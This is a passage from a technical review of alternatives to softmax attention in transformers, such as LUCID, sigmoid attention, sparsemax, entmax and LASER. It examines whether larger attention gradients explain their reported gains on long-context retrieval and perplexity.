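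Duvvuri and colleagues prove that the derivative of LUCID's effective weights with respect to the query is not zero. However, the derivative still has J as a factor, and the proof assumes that the softmax weights are not one-hot. Under the same assumptions, the derivative for ordinary attention is also nonzero. LUCID's advantage depends on the model learning to keep its softmax rows moderately flat, and nothing in the design enforces this.

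The correction requires solving a triangular system of equations, so the computation grows with the square of the text length, as in standard attention. Duvvuri and colleagues measured a training overhead of 0 to 5.5 per cent for three model designs. Generating 100 tokens after a 32,000-token context took 77 milliseconds with the correction and 76 without it. In models where tokens can attend in both directions, the system is no longer triangular and takes a lot of computation to solve.

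They trained models with about 1 billion parameters on texts of 2,048 tokens, then fine-tuned them for 500 steps on texts of 65,536 tokens. The table shows the models' accuracy at finding one or several hidden facts.

| Context | One fact, standard | One fact, LUCID | Several facts, standard | Several facts, LUCID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4K | 47.5% | 68.6% | 37.4% | 51.4% |
| 8K | 19.3% | 50.2% | 23.2% | 33.2% |
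| 16K | 2.0% | 15.0% | 4.0% | 14.0% |
| 32K | 0.0% | 1.0% | 4.0% | 12.0% |
| 64K | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |

The gains are large at 4,000 to 16,000 tokens, but both models fail at the full fine-tuning length. Training the standard model for 10 per cent more steps did not close the gap. On BABILong, a test of reasoning over facts scattered through long texts, a LUCID variant kept an accuracy of 0.21 to 0.25 from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens, while standard attention fell from 0.14 to almost zero. That variant also used a different position encoding, PaTH, so the comparison doesn't isolate the preconditioner's effect.

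### Periodic and self-adjusting replacements

*Escaping the Gradient Vanishing* (Wang, Liu and Liu, 2021), an early attempt to remove saturation, tested several periodic functions in place of the exponential. One of them, Sin-Softmax, passes each logit through a sine before the softmax, which keeps every logit between −1 and 1. This prevents saturation, but it also prevents sharp attention, because the largest weight in a row can be at most e², or about 7.4, times the smallest. In a row of 1,024 tokens, no weight can exceed about 0.007.

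The sine also has flat points, and raising a score past one of them lowers the token's weight. In small image classifiers with eight attention blocks, Sin-Softmax still raised accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 81.1 to 85.1 per cent. Normalising the scores before an ordinary softmax, a method similar to NormSoftmax, gave 82.3 per cent.

Zheng, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adjust Softmax*, multiply each attention weight by its own logit, which gives β_j = z_j a_j. The derivative of β_j with respect to z_j is

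a_j + z_j a_j(1 − a_j).

For a leading token with a weight close to 1, the second term vanishes but the first remains close to 1. The head can therefore lower the leader's logit quickly if the leader's value raises the loss. But this gradient doesn't depend on whether another token would be better. If the leader's value lowers the loss a little and another token's value would lower it much more, the gradient still raises the leader's logit further.

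Their recommended version multiplies a_j by (z_j − m)/(M − m) instead, where m is the smaller of zero and the row's lowest logit, and M is the larger of zero and the row's highest logit. If the leader's logit is positive, its factor is always 1, so the derivative of its output with respect to that logit is again a(1 − a). Every derivative of another token's output contains that token's own tiny weight. In a saturated row with a positive leading logit, this version therefore loses its gradient just as softmax does.

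### Sigmoid attention and sparse maps

Sigmoid attention gives each token a weight that does not depend on the other tokens:

a_j = σ(z_j + b).

Sigmoid attention applies a sigmoid to each logit separately, so the weights need not sum to 1. *Theory, Analysis, and Best Practices for Sigmoid Self-Attention* (Ramapuram, Danieli and colleagues, 2024) recommends adding a bias b = −log n to each logit, where n is the row length, to keep the output from growing with n. The Jacobian of the weights with respect to the logits is diagonal, with entries a_j(1 − a_j), so each weight saturates independently of the others.

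For n = 1,024, the bias b is −6.93. Suppose one token has a logit of 20 and another has 7. Softmax gives the second token a weight of about two millionths and almost no gradient. Sigmoid attention gives it a weight of 0.52 and a derivative of 0.25, near the maximum. But a token with a logit of 0 has a derivative of only 0.001, and a row with one weight near 1 and the rest near 0 is as saturated as it is under softmax.

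Sigmoid attention matched softmax in models for images, speech and text. In models with 7 billion parameters and an extra normalisation of the attention output, average accuracy was 59.6 per cent with sigmoid and 59.0 per cent with softmax. Sigmoid removes the competition between tokens, but this did not by itself make training stable. When Ramapuram and colleagues removed QK-norm from sigmoid models for speech recognition, the loss and gradient norm spiked.

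Sparse maps keep the competition but can set weights to exactly zero. Sparsemax, introduced in *From Softmax to Sparsemax* (2016), subtracts a threshold t from every logit and replaces negative results with zero:

a_j = max(z_j − t, 0),

where t makes the weights sum to 1. If k tokens have nonzero weights, and s is a vector with 1 for these tokens and 0 for the others, the Jacobian is

diag(s) − ssᵀ/k.

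The sparsemax Jacobian has norm 1 whenever at least two tokens have nonzero weights, however unequal those weights are. *Sparse Sequence-to-Sequence Models* (2019) gives the example that the Jacobian is the same for weights (0.99, 0.01, 0) and (0.5, 0.5, 0). The paper also introduces entmax, a family of maps with a parameter α that includes softmax at α = 1 and sparsemax at α = 2. The entmax Jacobian is diag(s) − ssᵀ/Σⱼsⱼ, where s_j = a_j^(2−α) for tokens with nonzero weight and 0 for the rest.

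The next table gives the derivative of the leader's weight with respect to its own logit when two tokens share all the weight.

| Leader's weight | Softmax | Entmax, α = 1.5 | Sparsemax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 0.0099 | 0.091 | 0.5 |
| 0.9999 | 0.0001 | 0.0099 | 0.5 |
| 1 | Never reached | 0 | 0 |

Sparsemax comes closest to combining sharp weights with a full gradient, but once the logit gap reaches 1, the leader takes all the weight and the whole Jacobian becomes exactly zero. For entmax with α = 1.5, this happens at a gap of 2. A token with zero weight gets no gradient through its own logit. If the wrong token leads by more than the limiting gap, the row can recover only if other rows or layers change its logits.

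The benefits reported for sparse attention mostly concern the weights themselves. Vasylenko and colleagues found that their version of entmax extrapolated to texts up to 1,000 times the training length on synthetic tasks. They attribute this to the exact zeros, which keep irrelevant tokens from receiving weight. *EntmaxKV* (2026) uses the zeros to skip tokens during text generation. Skipping them does not change the output if the program keeps every token with a nonzero weight.

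### Do larger gradients explain the gains?

Most of these papers assume that saturation holds back ordinary training. As evidence, Duvvuri and Dhillon report that in a 2.2-billion-parameter model, about 80 per cent of attention weights were below 0.001 and about 20 per cent were below one ten-millionth. But small weights do not imply a saturated row, since every weight is below 0.001 even in a perfectly flat row of 1,024 tokens, the training length they used.

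Five of the papers measured gradients or derivatives directly, though not the same ones.

| Design | Quantity measured | Compared with softmax |
|---|---|---|
| Sin-Softmax | Gradients in the attention blocks | Fewer close to zero |
| LASER | Gradient norm of the whole model | Larger throughout |
| Self-Adjust Softmax, plain | Gradient during training | Larger at first |
| Self-Adjust Softmax, recommended | Gradient during training | Similar or smaller at first, sometimes larger later |
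| LUCID | Off-diagonal entries of J in a toy model | Much larger |
| Sigmoid | Derivative of the layer's output with respect to its input | Smaller |

None of these measurements isolates the gradients that W_Q and W_K receive from saturated rows in a language model. Ramapuram and colleagues consider the smaller derivative an advantage because it makes the layer less sensitive to changes in its input.

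The results for Self-Adjust Softmax do not follow gradient size consistently. On a collection of books, with the widely used rotary position encoding, the perplexities were:

| Training length | Softmax | Plain version | Recommended version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 89.60 | 85.98 | 89.36 |
| 512 | 38.29 | 38.07 | 37.57 |
| 1,024 | 28.78 | 28.96 | 28.57 |

The plain version had larger early gradients and was clearly best at 128 tokens, but it was worse than softmax at 1,024. The recommended version beat softmax at every length, although its early gradients were no larger than softmax's. Over three random seeds at length 512, it averaged 37.48 (standard deviation 0.33), compared with 38.03 (standard deviation 0.22) for softmax.

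Duvvuri and Dhillon tested the role of gradient size by training with LAMB, which scales each layer's update to the size of its weights. LASER still lowered the test loss from 2.758 to 2.741, an improvement of 0.017 compared with 0.046 under AdamW. They conclude that larger gradients are not the only cause of the gain. However, LAMB removes differences in the overall size of an update but not in its direction, so LASER could still help by strengthening the contribution of saturated rows relative to others. The test therefore rules out only the explanation that LASER works entirely by increasing the overall size of updates.

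LASER also lets a head in effect select a different token for each component of its output. Suppose two tokens have values (10, 0) and (0, 10) and equal weights. Standard attention returns (5, 5), while LASER returns about (9.3, 9.3). Standard attention cannot produce that output from the same values with any weights, because its two components would always sum to 10.

QK-norm limits the logits, so it provides another check on why LASER helps. In a vision transformer, LASER reduced the error from 25.3 to 24.2 per cent without QK-norm and from 24.6 to 23.7 per cent with it. Since most of the gain remained with QK-norm, LASER is less likely to help by counteracting extreme logits, although attention can still saturate under QK-norm.

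LUCID lowered the training loss by 0.012 at a context length of 4,096 tokens and by 0.048 at 32,768. Duvvuri and colleagues attribute the larger gain in longer contexts to overlap between keys, which accumulates as the text grows. This benefit to retrieval does not depend on what happens to the gradients.

Replacing softmax can also let a head attend to nothing. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) lists sigmoid attention and other softmax replacements as remedies for attention sinks, so some of the gains from these replacements may come from this freedom.

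A more direct test would keep the output of softmax attention unchanged and replace J only in the backward pass. Any improvement would then have to come from the gradient. The reverse test would keep LASER's output but shrink its gradients to the size they would have under standard attention.

### When a vanishing gradient does no harm

As in the two-token training model, a small J can mean either that a head has finished learning or that it is stuck on a wrong token. If the head has finished learning, its output is already almost exactly the right token's value, so a larger gradient would have little to correct.

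Saturation can even be part of the correct solution. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) studies a task in which a model must act at one trigger position and do nothing elsewhere. To reach a low loss, a softmax model must put almost all its attention weight on the first token at every non-trigger position. A model with ReLU attention, whose weights don't have to sum to 1, solved the task with weights near zero on that token.

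The toy experiment in *LUCID* shows that a correct but saturated head can become a problem when the task changes. Duvvuri and colleagues trained a one-layer, one-head transformer to copy sequences of ten digits. Both softmax and LUCID learned this almost perfectly, but in the softmax model the off-diagonal entries of J fell about a thousandfold. The researchers then kept the weights and changed the task to averaging all digits so far. LUCID adapted within a few thousand steps, while the softmax model's loss stayed high.

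Copying is a favourable case for LUCID, since each position retrieves its own value and LUCID's cancellation is exact for the newest token. Still, the softmax model's small gradient did no harm until the right answer changed. Pre-training on a fixed mixture of text rarely involves such an abrupt change, but fine-tuning on a new task can. One could test whether the same thing happens in large models by measuring J for each head before fine-tuning, then checking whether the most saturated heads adapt most slowly.
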